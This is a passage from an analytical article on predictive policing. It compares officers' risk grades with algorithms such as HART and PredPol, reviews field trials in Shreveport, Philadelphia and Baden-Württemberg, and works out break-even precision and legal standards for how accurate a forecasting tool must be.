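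The method makes the strong assumption that, among cases with similar records, it is effectively random which ones led to police intervention. But an officer might step in because a victim sounded terrified, which no form records. The protected victims would then have been in more danger than their matches, the estimated effect of protection would be too small, and officers would look worse than they are. In the slides, Grogger replies that the records are detailed enough to predict police action well and that several ways of matching cases gave similar results. The gap between officers and a useful forecast is also wide, so unrecorded differences between cases would need to have a large effect to close it.

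The research also suggests why officers predict badly. They reacted too strongly to injuries, threats to children and threats to kill, and gave too little weight to alcohol and drug problems, which were present in nearly 40% of incidents and predicted violence. The form was also misleading, because a "yes" to 13 of its questions was associated with less violence, not more, once the researchers allowed for the other answers. Few officers remembered any training in risk assessment, and hardly any learned whether their past grades had been right.

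Grogger and colleagues found that using information from outside the questionnaire improved the predictions of more skilled officers but worsened those of less skilled ones.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

A force that replaces an officer's grade with an algorithm has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed case. Durham Constabulary made this decision openly with HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which it built with the University of Cambridge and introduced in the mid-2010s. HART was a random forest trained on about 104,000 records of people taken into custody between 2008 and 2012. It sorted people under arrest into three groups: those likely to commit a serious offence within two years, those likely to commit only a less serious one, and those likely to commit none. Custody officers used the result to help decide who could join a programme, meant for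 the middle group, that offered an alternative to prosecution.

The tool's designers called it a cautious error to put someone in too high a risk group, and a dangerous error to put someone who will commit a serious offence in too low a group. They deliberately set the model to make more cautious errors in order to make fewer dangerous ones. When they tested it on people arrested in 2013, it put about 63% in the right group. They could have raised that figure by weighting the errors equally, but the tool would then have missed more people who went on to commit serious offences. The errors are cautious from the public's side, but they could mean that a suspect loses the chance to avoid prosecution.

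In the Manchester data, the forecasts depended heavily on how errors were weighted. When Grogger and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, on the DASH answers and gave false alarms and missed victims equal weight, it flagged nobody. This was the most accurate choice available, but it was useless to victims. They then trained a random forest on two years of criminal and call histories, using a reduced share of the cases without violence for each tree. This made violence more common in the training samples than in reality, so more trees voted to flag a case. They adjusted the share until the model made about ten false alarms for each victim it missed. The table gives the results for the test sample, with some figures calculated from the published error rates.

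| About 16,200 calls, 1,900 followed by serious violence | Flagged | Precision | Capture rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | none | 0% | 88.2% |
| Officers' high-risk grade | about 1,380 | 15.6% | 11.2% | 82.3% |
| Algorithm, ten false alarms per miss | about 7,300 | about 18% | about 69% | about 60% |

The algorithm found about six times as many victims who later suffered serious violence as the officers did, mainly because it flagged 45% of all calls. Its precision was only slightly higher than the officers'. It also has the worst overall accuracy in the table, so a law setting a minimum overall accuracy would rule it out but allow a force to flag nobody.

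A fairer test of skill is to let the algorithm flag only as many cases as the officers did. When trained on the DASH answers, it cut the share of unflagged cases that ended in violence from 11.5% to about 11%. It found roughly 70 more of the 1,900 victims in this sample. Training it on criminal histories worked better, and adding the DASH answers to the histories made little further difference. The algorithm was therefore only modestly better than the officers at the same task. According to Grogger's slides, its best AUC was 0.64, within the range of 0.58 to 0.67 that most rival questionnaires average in other studies.

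### A weak tool against weak judgement

Grogger argues that these results still favour the algorithm, because abandoning risk assessment would leave many victims without help when prosecutors bring no charges, and training officers to assess risk well looks unrealistic. Algorithms beat almost two thirds of radiologists at reading chest X-rays, even though radiologists train for years. London police recruits get 16 weeks in a classroom to learn their whole job. In a review of 136 studies, formulas matched or beat human judgement about three quarters of the time. Grogger says that every system makes tragic mistakes, so the aim should be to make as few as possible.

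This argument is strong when the police have to make a forecast anyway. An officer at a domestic abuse call must choose a risk grade, which determines who gets scarce protection. If the officer's grade is barely better than chance, a modest improvement in accuracy will protect more people, and a mistaken high grade mostly means the force provides some unneeded support.

One reply is that an algorithm repeats the same mistake in every case. No officer in the Manchester data handled more than 282 domestic abuse calls, so one officer's repeated mistake affected a few hundred couples at most, while a model's affects all of them. The model based on histories has less information when a couple has never called before, and about a quarter of the cases of serious violence followed a first call. It would tend to underrate the danger to those victims systematically, whereas some officers would notice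 it. A programming error also repeats across cases, as the developers of a UK violence-forecasting tool halted in 2020 discovered.

A consistent mistake is also easier to find and correct. Because one formula had scored everyone, Heller and colleagues could see that their model overstated the risk for some Hispanic people. Finding the officers' habits took years of records and a new statistical method, and correcting them would mean retraining a whole force. But somebody has to check a model to find its mistakes, and in Chicago nobody evaluated any of four successive versions of the list.

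Another reply is that people find a score harder to challenge than an officer's opinion. A defence lawyer can ask an officer to explain a judgement, but a random forest's score doesn't come with a simple list of reasons. Scores can also reach agencies outside the police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that officers had begun writing them into arrest reports in 2015, and that prosecutors sometimes received them with a defendant's records. None of the outside agencies had guidance on what the scores meant.

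A force can reduce this problem by choosing a simpler model. The ten-item formula for Chicago found 86% as many victims as the full model. The police could print it on one page, so a person it scored could point out, for example, that one of the arrests it counted had never led to a charge. The force would still have to justify the formula, but the person would know what to dispute.

A force can use both an algorithm and officers' judgement. Grogger and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a model based on histories should sort incoming calls, so that call handlers had more time to question the callers it flagged. Those callers would then be assessed with a more discriminating test. The researchers tried using the DASH answers for this second test, but it flagged hardly anyone, so a suitable one does not yet exist. *Domestic abuse*, a 2025 policy brief by Bahl, Grogger and colleagues, still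 recommends building such tools into the systems that handle calls. The evidence on officers' skill suggests limiting when they overrule a model. An officer who has heard a credible threat has information the model lacks, but one who simply weighs the criminal record differently will usually make the forecast worse.

The case for a weak tool is much weaker when no officer would otherwise have made a forecast. Nobody in Chicago was ranking 400,000 people by hand before the list existed, so most of them would have had no score without it. A high score could lead to a police visit, and under the department's orders a person who had been visited could face harsher charges at the next arrest. Even the far better model by Heller and colleagues would have been wrong about 417 of its top 500 people. Heller and colleagues also had no measure of how well Chicago's detectives already picked out likely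 shooters, so a force that used the model for that purpose could not claim to be improving on the detectives' judgement.

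## Does a more accurate forecast lead to less crime?

A forecast reduces crime only if it is right, if officers act on it, and if their presence then stops something from happening. The number of crimes prevented is a product:

crimes prevented = crimes expected × capture rate × share of captured crimes that patrols cover × share of those that patrols prevent

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a police division expects 200 burglaries next year. 10% of them would fall inside the boxes the software marks on a map, officers would be nearby for half of those, and they would prevent 30% of the burglaries they were near. The software would then prevent three burglaries. More accurate software whose boxes captured 15% would prevent 4.5, but so would the old software if officers were nearby for three quarters of the burglaries in its boxes. If officers ignore the map, as they did in Plainfield,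 the software prevents none, however accurate it is.

### Shreveport: a forecast against an ordinary map

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomised trial of predictive policing in 2012. Analysts divided the city into 400-foot-square cells and estimated each cell's chance of at least one property crime in the coming month. They coloured cells orange if the chance was 40% to 60%, and red if it was higher. Three of six districts with similar crime trends, chosen at random, used these maps, while the other three used ordinary maps of recent property crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the trial tested whether the forecasts worked better than the ordinary maps.

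In RAND's evaluation, published in 2014, property crime in the forecast districts fell by about 40 offences per district (11%) over seven months, compared with the same months of the previous year. It fell by about 24 (7%) in the other districts. The difference of 16 offences had a standard error of 54, so it was not statistically significant.

Officers may have learned little from the forecast. The flagged cells hardly changed from month to month, and evaluators riding in patrol cars heard officers say, when they saw a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the trial, later advised checking whether forecast maps and hot spot maps send officers to different places. If they don't, there is no difference for a field trial to measure.

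The patrols also varied. The monthly meetings meant to settle on common tactics never took place. One commander, who ran two of the forecast districts, used two-officer cars that did not answer routine calls. These officers stopped people for minor violations and asked them about local property crime. In the third district, officers looked for truants and drugs between calls. Overtime across the three districts fell from about 1,200 hours a month at the start to just over 400 in the last four months.

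In the first commander's districts, property crime fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts during the first four months. RAND warned against concluding from this that a forecast works when officers follow it up energetically, because tactics had not been randomly assigned to districts, the evaluators had run many tests, and gaps of similar size had appeared between the two groups in earlier years.

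RAND also estimated that the forecast districts spent 6% to 10% less on these operations. They used about 5,200 officer hours, against 6,000 in the other group. The saving is real only if the forecast districts would otherwise have used as many hours as the other group, which RAND thought likely but could not check.

### Philadelphia: what officers should do in the box

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) assumed that the software could forecast better than chance and tested what police should do with its forecasts. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, they randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In one group, supervisors told officers about the flagged areas at roll call and asked them to pay attention to those areas when they could. A second group also had a marked car that worked only in those areas, and a third had an unmarked car, often with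 plain-clothes officers. The last group had no access to the software. The trial covered property crime on day shifts in the summer of 2015 and violent crime on evening shifts the following winter.

The software, HunchLab, picked three 500-foot cells in each district for each eight-hour shift. The researchers limited its accuracy in two ways. They required it to pick three cells even in quiet districts, and they had it vary its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same place was boring. Because officers had to drive through nearby streets to reach the cells, the researchers also counted crime in the cells next to them. In the districts without the software, these wider areas covered about 7% of the land and contained 14% of the property crime, a PAI of about 2.

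Police cars in Philadelphia had no location trackers, so observers rode along on 101 shifts. In the property crime phase, there were only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift when at least half of the observed cars were in their assigned areas. Some crews left to process an arrest, and some cars broke down.

| Change in crime compared with districts without the software | Property crime | Violent crime |
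|---|---|---|
| Officers told at roll call | 11% more | 56% more |
| Marked car | 31% fewer | 24% more |
| Unmarked car | 13% more | 4% more |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For marked cars and property crime, the data are consistent with anything from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. The increases in violent crime are based on very few events, since the areas in the five comparison districts had only 24 violent crimes in three months.

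Even if the 31% reduction is real, it is small in absolute terms. *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, the researchers' own summary, puts it at three fewer crimes per district in three months. The researchers estimate that a marked car in each of 21 districts, every day of the year, would prevent 256 property crimes. Philadelphia records about 47,000 a year, so that would be a reduction of roughly half of one percent. Preventing each crime would take about 240 hours of patrol-car time that would otherwise go to other work, such as answering calls.

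The benefit might extend beyond the cells. Property crime across whole districts was 3% to 8% lower with marked cars than in the comparison districts, and crime also fell in the eight hours after the patrols ended, though not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers treat the district-wide result as exploratory. On their graph, crime began to fall before the patrols started, which they attribute partly to how they smoothed the data.

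The trial offers weak evidence that sending marked cars to the forecast areas works better than telling officers about those areas at roll call. It did not test whether the forecast itself helped, because no group sent marked cars to the blocks with the most crime the year before, which might have worked just as well. HunchLab's maker sold it in 2018 to ShotSpotter, now SoundThinking, which renamed it Missions.

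### Why a real reduction can look like noise

Two of the Philadelphia researchers, Taylor and Ratcliffe, then calculated their trial's statistical power in *Was the pope to blame* (2020) to see whether the trial could have succeeded. Power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

In the three flagged cells, not counting their neighbours, at least one property crime occurred on 3.3% of shifts in the districts without the software and on 1.3% in the districts with marked cars. That is a 60% difference, but over five districts and 90 days it amounts to about 15 shifts with a crime compared with about 6. With counts this small, one thief who committed several crimes could have created the difference or erased it.

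Taylor and Ratcliffe found that even if marked cars had cut crime by 60%, the trial would have had only a 14% chance of detecting the effect according to a standard formula, or 25% in simulations based on the trial's own data. They also considered different versions of the trial, including one without Pope Francis's visit in September 2015, which had tied up the police. Without the visit, the property crime phase might have run for twice as long.

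| Version of the trial | Power, standard formula | Power, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of 5 | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts instead of 10 | 32% | 63% |
| Flagged areas 5 times as large | 36% | over 99% |
| Flagged areas 10 times as large | 63% | over 99% |
| Flagged areas 15 times as large | 85% | over 99% |

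Doubling the trial's length made no difference because the researchers had assigned whole districts to each group, and more days in the same five districts provide little information about how those districts differ from others. Even a city the size of London would not have had enough districts for this design. The Los Angeles trial instead assigned each day at random.

Only larger areas solved the problem by themselves, but the calculation assumes that crime rises in proportion to the area and that one car is as effective in 45 cells as in three, and neither is likely. Taylor and Ratcliffe's simulations allow for some loss, and with areas five times as large, they could detect a 35% cut in crime instead of a 60% cut. Larger areas make a forecast's benefits easier to detect, but they also bring more residents under police attention and give up the block-by-block detail that vendors sell.

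The Shreveport trial also had low statistical power. RAND calculated that the trial could detect only a drop in crime of about 30% or more, so it would probably have missed a 10% drop, which would still be worth having. Low power also tends to exaggerate positive results, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance. The 35% drop in Shreveport's first four months may be an example.

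### Burglary alerts in Germany and the Netherlands

Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, a commercial tool that forecasts repeat burglaries, in and around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. When someone reports a break-in that fits certain patterns, the software can raise an alert for the area within 500 metres of it, usually lasting seven days. An operator decides whether to accept the alert, and can also issue alerts that the software did not generate.

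Baden-Württemberg's first trial ran from October 2015 to April 2016 without a randomised comparison. *Predictive Policing* (Gerstner, 2019) reports that the trial's evaluator concluded police could forecast a raised risk of burglary to some extent, but that the preventive effect was moderate. The state's data protection commissioner said in a press release, *Big Data bei der Polizei* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2017), that the software had hardly any positive effects. The police let the licence lapse at the end of 2016, partly because the results were unclear, but began a second trial of the software in August 2017.

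Gerstner and Dohse (2023) randomised the alerts this time, in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*. After an operator accepted an alert, a random number determined whether local officers received it. Of 171 alerts, 95 were sent and 76 were withheld.

Officers responded to the alerts, spending 100% to 125% more time than usual in the alert areas over the whole trial. They also spent about 30% to 75% more time around burglaries without an active alert. In Stuttgart, each alert took an average of 79 hours of police work.

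The effect on burglary was much less clear. Thirty further burglaries followed the 76 silent alerts, or 0.39 per alert, and 34 followed the 95 active ones, or 0.36 per alert. Gerstner and Dohse then adjusted for police presence, the distance to the nearest main-road junction and the distance to the area where the software expected repeats. With these adjustments, an active alert was associated with 0.29 fewer burglaries, a statistically significant difference.

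There are reasons to doubt the adjusted figure. It became statistically significant only when the evaluators also adjusted for distance to a main road, and they acknowledge that the mechanism is hard to explain. Adjusting for police presence is also questionable, because alerts could prevent burglaries mainly by increasing it. Even if the figure is right, Stuttgart's police spent about 270 hours for each burglary prevented, although they would have spent some of those hours in the same areas anyway.

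Home burglaries also fell across Germany, from about 167,000 in 2015 to 117,000 in 2017, in states with and without forecasting software. A police force that bought a tool at the peak could easily credit it with the decline. Because burglaries were falling, the evaluators had few alerts to study.

Three Swiss cantons have also used the software, and AlgorithmWatch's *Precobs* reports that they were far from the best performers on burglary. This is weak evidence against the tool because cantons differ in many other ways, but it gives a buyer no reason to expect a large effect.

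The Amsterdam police developed the Crime Anticipation System, which marks squares 125 metres on a side, and the Dutch national police began rolling it out across the country in 2017. The Dutch Police Academy evaluated the pilot and could not show that the system reduced burglary, so the rollout went ahead without that evidence.

### The stronger evidence for ordinary hot spot patrols

Police have much better evidence for sending officers to places with a long record of crime. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2012 review by the Campbell Collaboration, which pools studies of social programmes. In that review, 80% of hot spot interventions reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder, though this figure doesn't measure how much crime they prevented. Many of the programmes were also expensive because they put officers on foot for 16 hours a day or saturated an area with patrols.

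Patrols may move crime rather than prevent it. When other researchers described two police cars passing in quick succession to more than 130 offenders, 63% said they would go to another place or wait for another time, and 23% said they would give up for the day. But RAND notes that studies of hot spot policing tend to find less crime in the surrounding streets as well.

In the earlier randomised trials, researchers chose the hot spots using a year or more of crime data. The best evidence that patrols work therefore comes from places that a simple baseline would pick. To reduce crime further, a new tool has to find better places or get officers to visit these ones more often.

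A tool could help without being more accurate. Operators in Baden-Württemberg thought that patrol officers accepted instructions more readily when the instructions came with an alert. In Philadelphia, though, telling officers about the forecast boxes at roll call had no visible effect.

A minimum accuracy standard can screen out tools that choose no better places than last year's list of high-crime places, since they would not help police choose where to patrol. Passing the standard does not show that crime will fall, because that also depends on the patrols.

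For most tools, a field trial cannot show whether a more accurate forecast reduces crime, because the effect would be too small to detect. In Southwest Los Angeles, for example, software might capture one extra crime a month. Even if officers prevented a third of these, the division would have four fewer crimes a year, out of about 3,000. A force can still measure how many extra crimes the tool captures, and use hot spot research to estimate how many of them patrols would prevent.

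## How could a minimum standard be worked out?

Measuring how many extra crimes a tool captures does not show how many it should capture. Whoever sets a minimum standard could choose a required accuracy figure in advance, require the tool to beat a simple rule by some margin, calculate the precision at which acting on a forecast is worthwhile, or demand more accuracy for more intrusive police action. A workable standard probably needs at least two of these.

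### A fixed number

If a law required the predicted crime to occur in at least 10% of flagged places, vendors would know the requirement before they bid, and a journalist or defence lawyer could use a list of forecasts and crimes to check whether a tool met it. A tool that fell short would fail even if it was more accurate than the old method.

But a single minimum would apply equally to rare and common crimes. Plainfield received so many forecasts that even perfect software could not have exceeded 2.4% precision for robbery and assault, so a 10% rule would have banned any software used that way. The University of Chicago's model, which reached 43% for property crime, would have passed. Such a rule would favour forecasts of frequent, minor offences over forecasts of shootings, which few legislators would want.

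A regulator could set a separate minimum for each crime, cell size and time window, but it would then have to explain why the minimum is, say, 2% for robbery and 15% for theft. The explanation has to come from a comparison with other methods or an estimate of the harm mistakes cause.

### A margin over the best simple rule

Many of these difficulties shrink when a regulator compares two methods on the same records. If robbery is rare, the software and a list of the blocks with the most crime last year both score low. If victims report only 40% of burglaries in every area, both methods lose the same share of their hits. The difference between their scores also shows how much accuracy the police would gain by buying the software.

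*Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* sets out the case for judging a tool against current practice, which Ratcliffe also proposed. Police who wait for a perfect algorithm may keep using a method that is worse than an imperfect one.

The weakness of comparing a tool with current practice is that current practice may be poor. In Los Angeles, the algorithm predicted more than twice as much crime as the analysts, who predicted about 2%. Andrew Ferguson said of this result that "being better than terrible is not necessarily worth the investment". The same problem arises with fairness. *Five Ethical Challenges* points out that matching the ethnic mix of arrests under the analysts is no achievement for PredPol if the analysts' patrols already led to too many arrests of Black and Latino people.

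Someone also has to choose how much better than last year's list the software must be. In Southwest Los Angeles, software that beat the list by 10% might prevent about four crimes a year. Hunt, Saunders and Kilmer (2018), in *Estimates of Law Enforcement Costs by Crime Type for Benefit-Cost Analyses*, estimate that police labour on a serious property crime costs about $1,300. Preventing four would save about $5,200 a year, so a licence costing more than that would not pay for itself out of the police budget.

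A 10% margin is also hard to detect. In that division it meant 46 crimes compared with 42 over 117 days, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the two methods flagged entirely different boxes, a force would need about 12 years of data at that rate to confirm the advantage reliably. It would need less if they flagged some of the same boxes, because only the boxes on which the methods disagree affect the comparison.

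The rule must also specify the baseline, because a vendor allowed to choose would pick random boxes. The Queensland tests showed that no simple method is best everywhere. A force could test several on older data, then compare the software with the best of them on newer data. If it chose the best method after seeing the scores on the newer data, it would sometimes reject good software because one method had been lucky.

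### Break-even precision

Comparing the tool's map with one made by a simple rule shows which to use, but not whether either is good enough to act on. Officers following either map might visit places where they do more harm than good, so a minimum standard also depends on the harms and benefits of a visit.

Suppose officers visit 1,000 flagged boxes. The number of boxes where a crime would occur is 1,000 times the precision, assuming one crime in each. The visits prevent some share of those crimes, and each prevented crime saves a certain amount. Against this, every visit has a cost and may do some harm. Dividing by 1,000 gives the condition for a single visit:

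precision × share of crime prevented × cost of the crime ≥ cost of acting + harm to those wrongly targeted

Rearranged, it gives the precision at which the two sides are equal:

break-even precision = (cost of acting + harm to those wrongly targeted) ÷ (share of crime prevented × cost of the crime)

This calculation averages the harm over all visits. A stricter version would count harm only from false alarms, but it gives almost the same result when nearly every flag is a false alarm. Wheeler, writing about bail, argues that the calculation should count harm to everyone. A man who loses his job because he is in jail is harmed whether or not he would have committed another crime.

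For a first estimate, suppose that a visit costs $40, about half an hour of an officer's time, that visits prevent 15% of the crimes that would have happened in the box, and that they do no harm. Wheeler puts the police labour spent on an aggravated assault in Texas at about $8,000. The break-even precision is then 40 ÷ (0.15 × 8,000), or 3.3%. If an assault instead costs society $100,000, the break-even precision falls to 40 ÷ (0.15 × 100,000), or 0.27%. PredPol's precision for robbery and assault in Plainfield was 0.6%, which is below the first threshold but above the second.

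A tool can also meet the minimum standard on average while flagging some boxes that are not worth visiting. If a force flags 20 boxes with an average precision of 4%, the top ten might have a precision of 7% and the bottom ten 1%. With a break-even precision of 3.3%, the tool meets the standard, but the force should visit only the top ten. A force can therefore use the break-even figure to set its alert cut-off as well as a minimum standard.

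A sensible rule would require a tool to reach the break-even precision and to beat the best simple baseline by enough to cover its price. If last year's list also reaches the break-even 3.3%, the force should patrol, but it can use the list instead of buying the software.

### What is a prevented crime worth?

The $100,000 figure comes from surveys. Wheeler (2026) explains and rejects this method in *Notes on Valuing the Cost of Crime*. Researchers ask people whether they would pay, say, $100 in extra tax for a measure that cuts the risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If people say yes, the researchers multiply $100 by 100,000 and value a life at $10 million. People easily agree to payments they will never have to make. In one survey about street lighting, respondents who earned $1 for taking part said they would pay an average of $200 for better lights.

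Wheeler would count only costs that somebody can verify. A police chief who prevents ten assaults can show a saving of roughly $100,000 in labour. Hospital bills are real costs, but they do not belong in a police budget, because in New York the public insurance scheme Medicaid pays for more than 70% of hospital stays caused by gun violence.

This is a good way to decide what a police department can afford, but a poor way to decide what residents should put up with, because counting only police labour leaves out the victim's injuries. The labour cost of an assault also falls if detectives spend less time on it, so a force that neglected assaults would conclude that they were hardly worth preventing.

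Better surveys can answer part of Wheeler's objection. Holz, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Policing*, asked 1,035 American renters to choose between imaginary homes with different rents, crime rates and other features. Respondents would pay $9 a month to live where there was one fewer violent crime a year per 10,000 residents. That many residents make up about 4,348 households, so the value of preventing one violent crime is $9 × 12 months × 4,348 households, or about $470,000. The researchers repeated the task with students looking for housing, who had a reason to be honest because they received real recommendations based on their answers. The students' answers implied much the same trade-off between crime and police force.

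The share of crime that patrols prevent is just as uncertain. *Evaluation report on Grip and bespoke-funded hot spot policing* (Jeffery, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a Home Office programme that paid 20 police forces in England and Wales to patrol violent places. Violence and robbery were 7% lower on days with patrols than on days without, and the true figure was probably between 2% and 10.7%. By that measure, the 15% assumed above is generous. *Hot spots policing as part of a city-wide violent crime reduction strategy* (Smith, Tillyer and Tregle) found that violent crime in Dallas fell by 11% on average in the places police targeted.

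Smaller English trials gave much larger figures. The University of Cambridge (2021) reported that crime severity scores were 44% to 88% lower on days with foot patrols. Those scores give more weight to serious crimes, so one stabbing can change them a great deal. Jeffery and colleagues also note that pilots tend to show larger effects than national programmes.

The table shows break-even precision calculated from these sources, still without counting any harm. The American rows use the same assumed $40 and 15%. For the English rows, the cost of a patrol is the programme's funding divided by the number of patrols.

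| Source of the crime's value | Cost of a visit | Share prevented | Cost of the crime | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police labour, aggravated assault (Texas) | $40 | 15% | $8,000 | 3.3% |
| Police labour, serious violent crime (US average) | $40 | 15% | $10,900 | 2.4% |
| Police labour, serious property crime (US average) | $40 | 15% | $1,300 | 20.5% |
| Older surveys, aggravated assault | $40 | 15% | $100,000 | 0.27% |
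| Holz and colleagues' survey, violent crime | $40 | 15% | $470,000 | 0.06% |
| Home Office, violence and robbery, Essex | £51 | 7% | £32,500 | 2.2% |
| Home Office, violence and robbery, all 20 forces | £242 | 7% | £32,500 | 10.7% |

The figures in the English rows are rough because the funding also paid for analysis and other work, two forces could not count all their patrols, and a patrol could last from 15 minutes to eight hours. The £32,500 is high partly because the Home Office assumed that for every recorded crime prevented, patrols also prevented others that nobody reported. For robbery, it therefore multiplied the cost of one offence by 4.3.

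Plainfield's forecasts meet the minimum only in the two rows that use American survey values. If only police labour is counted, burglary forecasts have almost no chance of meeting it, since they would need a precision of 20.5%, about 200 times what PredPol achieved in Plainfield.

*Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* (Home Office, 2025) found no statistically significant effect on violence and robbery in the programme's second year. If the true share of crimes prevented was zero, no level of precision would justify the patrols. The Home Office thinks the most likely explanation is that forces carried out the patrols less well, though repeated patrols may also have deterred offenders on the days in between, which the comparison would not measure. Police did solve more crimes on patrolled days, a benefit the Home Office could not value in money. A standard based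 on first-year results would have been out of date within a year, so any break-even figure needs regular revision.

Many forces could not make this revision because they lack the data. *Policing's Information Problem* notes that police cannot tell whether crime analysis units are worth their cost, or whether overtime is better than hiring more officers. Even where cost estimates exist, *The Role of the Cost‐of‐Crime Literature in Bridging the Gap* treats their ranking of crimes by severity as more reliable than their dollar amounts. A regulator can therefore be fairly sure that a burglary tool needs higher precision than a robbery tool, but much less sure that the right figure for robbery is 2.4%.

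### Adding the harm

The figures in the table leave out any harm caused by police visits. Holz and colleagues' survey gives one way to put a dollar value on that harm, because the same renters also chose between neighbourhoods with different rates of police use of force. They would pay $35 a month to avoid one use of force a year per 10,000 residents. That is about $1.8 million per incident, roughly four times the value of avoiding a violent crime.

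The researchers then used Chicago's shift rota, which puts slightly more officers on duty on some days than on others, to estimate how an extra officer affects crime and the use of force. Extra patrol officers had no detectable effect on either. An extra tactical officer, who does more confrontational work, prevented 0.0072 violent crimes per shift and added 0.003 uses of force.

At $1.8 million each, 0.003 uses of force per shift cost about $5,500, or around $340 for a half-hour visit. Adding that to the $40 raises the break-even precision from 0.06% to about 0.5%, using the survey's value for a violent crime. Plainfield's 0.6% would barely pass. A patrol car parked on a quiet street probably causes much less harm than a tactical team, so $340 is probably too high for the visits PredPol was meant to prompt. For aggressive patrols, though, the harm could cost several times as much as the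 officers' time.

Holz and colleagues calculate that a tactical officer has to prevent at least five violent crimes for each use of force to justify the officer's salary and the harm done. In Chicago, the estimate was 2.3, though it was too uncertain to rule out breaking even. More accurate forecasts could close the gap only if they more than doubled the crimes prevented per shift without adding force. That is a lot to expect when software captures, at best, about twice as much crime as analysts do.

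The calculation has to count the same kinds of harm from patrols as from crime. If a force values an assault at $8,000 of labour, it has left out the victim's suffering, so adding $340 for the suffering of people whom officers hurt would make patrols look worse than they are. Counting the victim's suffering but leaving out the harm officers do would make patrols look better than they are.

### When the required precision is above 100%

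The calculation can also show that an intervention is too expensive for any forecast to make it worthwhile. Wheeler's *The limit on the cost efficiency of gun violence interventions* (2022) considers READI Chicago, the voluntary programme that offered men at high risk a job and therapy. It cost about $60,000 a person. Wheeler assumes that a forecast can at best find people with a 10% risk of being involved in a shooting, and that the programme halves the risk. The programme would then have to treat 20 people to prevent one shooting, at a cost of $1.2 million. Even if it always worked, it would cost $600,000 per shooting prevented.

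Wheeler compares this with estimates from Everytown, a group that campaigns against gun violence, of $50,000 for a non-fatal shooting and $270,000 for a death. With those values, the break-even precision is 44% if every shooting is fatal and 240% if none is. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so by these estimates the programme cannot pay for itself by preventing non-fatal shootings alone.

But those costs are narrowly defined. Everytown's *Methodological Note for The Economic Cost of Gun Violence* (2022) gives a broader total of $557 billion a year for 40,000 deaths and 76,000 injuries, or about $4.8 million for each person shot. At that value, the break-even precision is 2.5%, which the programme easily meets.

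*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023), which reports the randomised trial of READI, also uses broad costs. It estimates savings of $182,000 to $916,000 per participant, between 4 and 18 times the cost. Wheeler doubts the values it puts on crime, but the forecasts are similar, since the comparison group had 11 shootings and homicides per 100 men over 20 months, close to Wheeler's 10%. The trial found no significant change in its main measure of serious violence. The savings come largely from a 65% fall in arrests for shootings and homicides, which could be due to chance.

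READI also differs from a police visit because a man wrongly forecast to be shot still gets a job, so the harm term in the formula is probably negative. That lowers the precision the programme needs and is a good reason to set a lower standard for offers of help than for enforcement.

### A standard that rises with the intrusion

The cost calculation gives different answers for different actions. Wheeler's bail example applies the same method as the patrol one. Holding someone for 90 days before trial costs $200 plus $50 a day, or $4,700, and the average new crime is assumed to cost $10,000. Detention prevents any new crime while it lasts, so the break-even risk is 47%, compared with 3.3% for a patrol visit. Including lost wages and other harm to the person in jail would raise the threshold for detention.

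A regulator could set a higher standard for each more serious action without putting a price on the harms, going from a patrol to a warning at someone's door, a stop, a search and an arrest. This suits harms such as humiliation that are hard to price. American law already works this way, since an officer needs "reasonable suspicion" that someone is involved in crime to stop them, and the stronger "probable cause" to arrest them.

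The main weakness is that nobody has agreed on the numbers. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Elizabeth Joh said that courts judge reasonable suspicion by the "totality of the circumstances", so an officer can combine tips, observations and inferences. The Supreme Court has resisted pressure to state how likely guilt must be, and in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) it wrote that nobody can turn probable cause into a percentage. Joh expects courts to treat a crime forecast as one more circumstance, so the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, is unlikely to restrain these tools much.

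The Supreme Court has come closest to this question in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-sniffing dog. Florida's highest court had required evidence of the dog's record in the field, including its false alarms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It reasoned that field records can mislead, because a dog may correctly smell drugs that the officer fails to find, and that a controlled test is better evidence. Crime forecasts have a similar problem, since police records also miss real crimes. By the same logic, a court could accept a vendor's certificate without asking how often the tool had been wrong in the field.

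Some legal scholars want a numerical standard. Christopher Slobogin has long argued that the justification police need should be proportionate to the intrusion, and that for an algorithm this can be expressed as a success rate. A survey that C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982 offers a rough guide. On average, the federal judges surveyed put reasonable suspicion at about 30% and probable cause at about 45%. Under a 30% rule, a police force would have to show that about three in ten of the stops its tool prompted had uncovered the predicted crime. Police could measure this themselves by counting the stops and how many of them uncovered that crime.

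Ferguson (2017), in *Policing Predictive Policing*, lists nine issues that police should settle before they adopt a tool, including data, method, transparency and accountability. Error rates are one part of method. A tool with a good success rate could still fail on his list, for example because nobody outside the company that made it can examine it. He also warns that predicting who will commit a crime raises different concerns from predicting where one will happen.

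A success rate of 30% would rule out almost every existing forecast as the sole reason for a stop. Place-based forecasts do not identify individuals. Heller and colleagues' model for Chicago does, and 16.6% of the 500 people it ranked at highest risk were shot within 18 months, which is about 1 in 3,300 on an average day. Even if the model had predicted who would shoot, it would have given an officer almost no evidence of what a man was doing when the officer saw him on the pavement.

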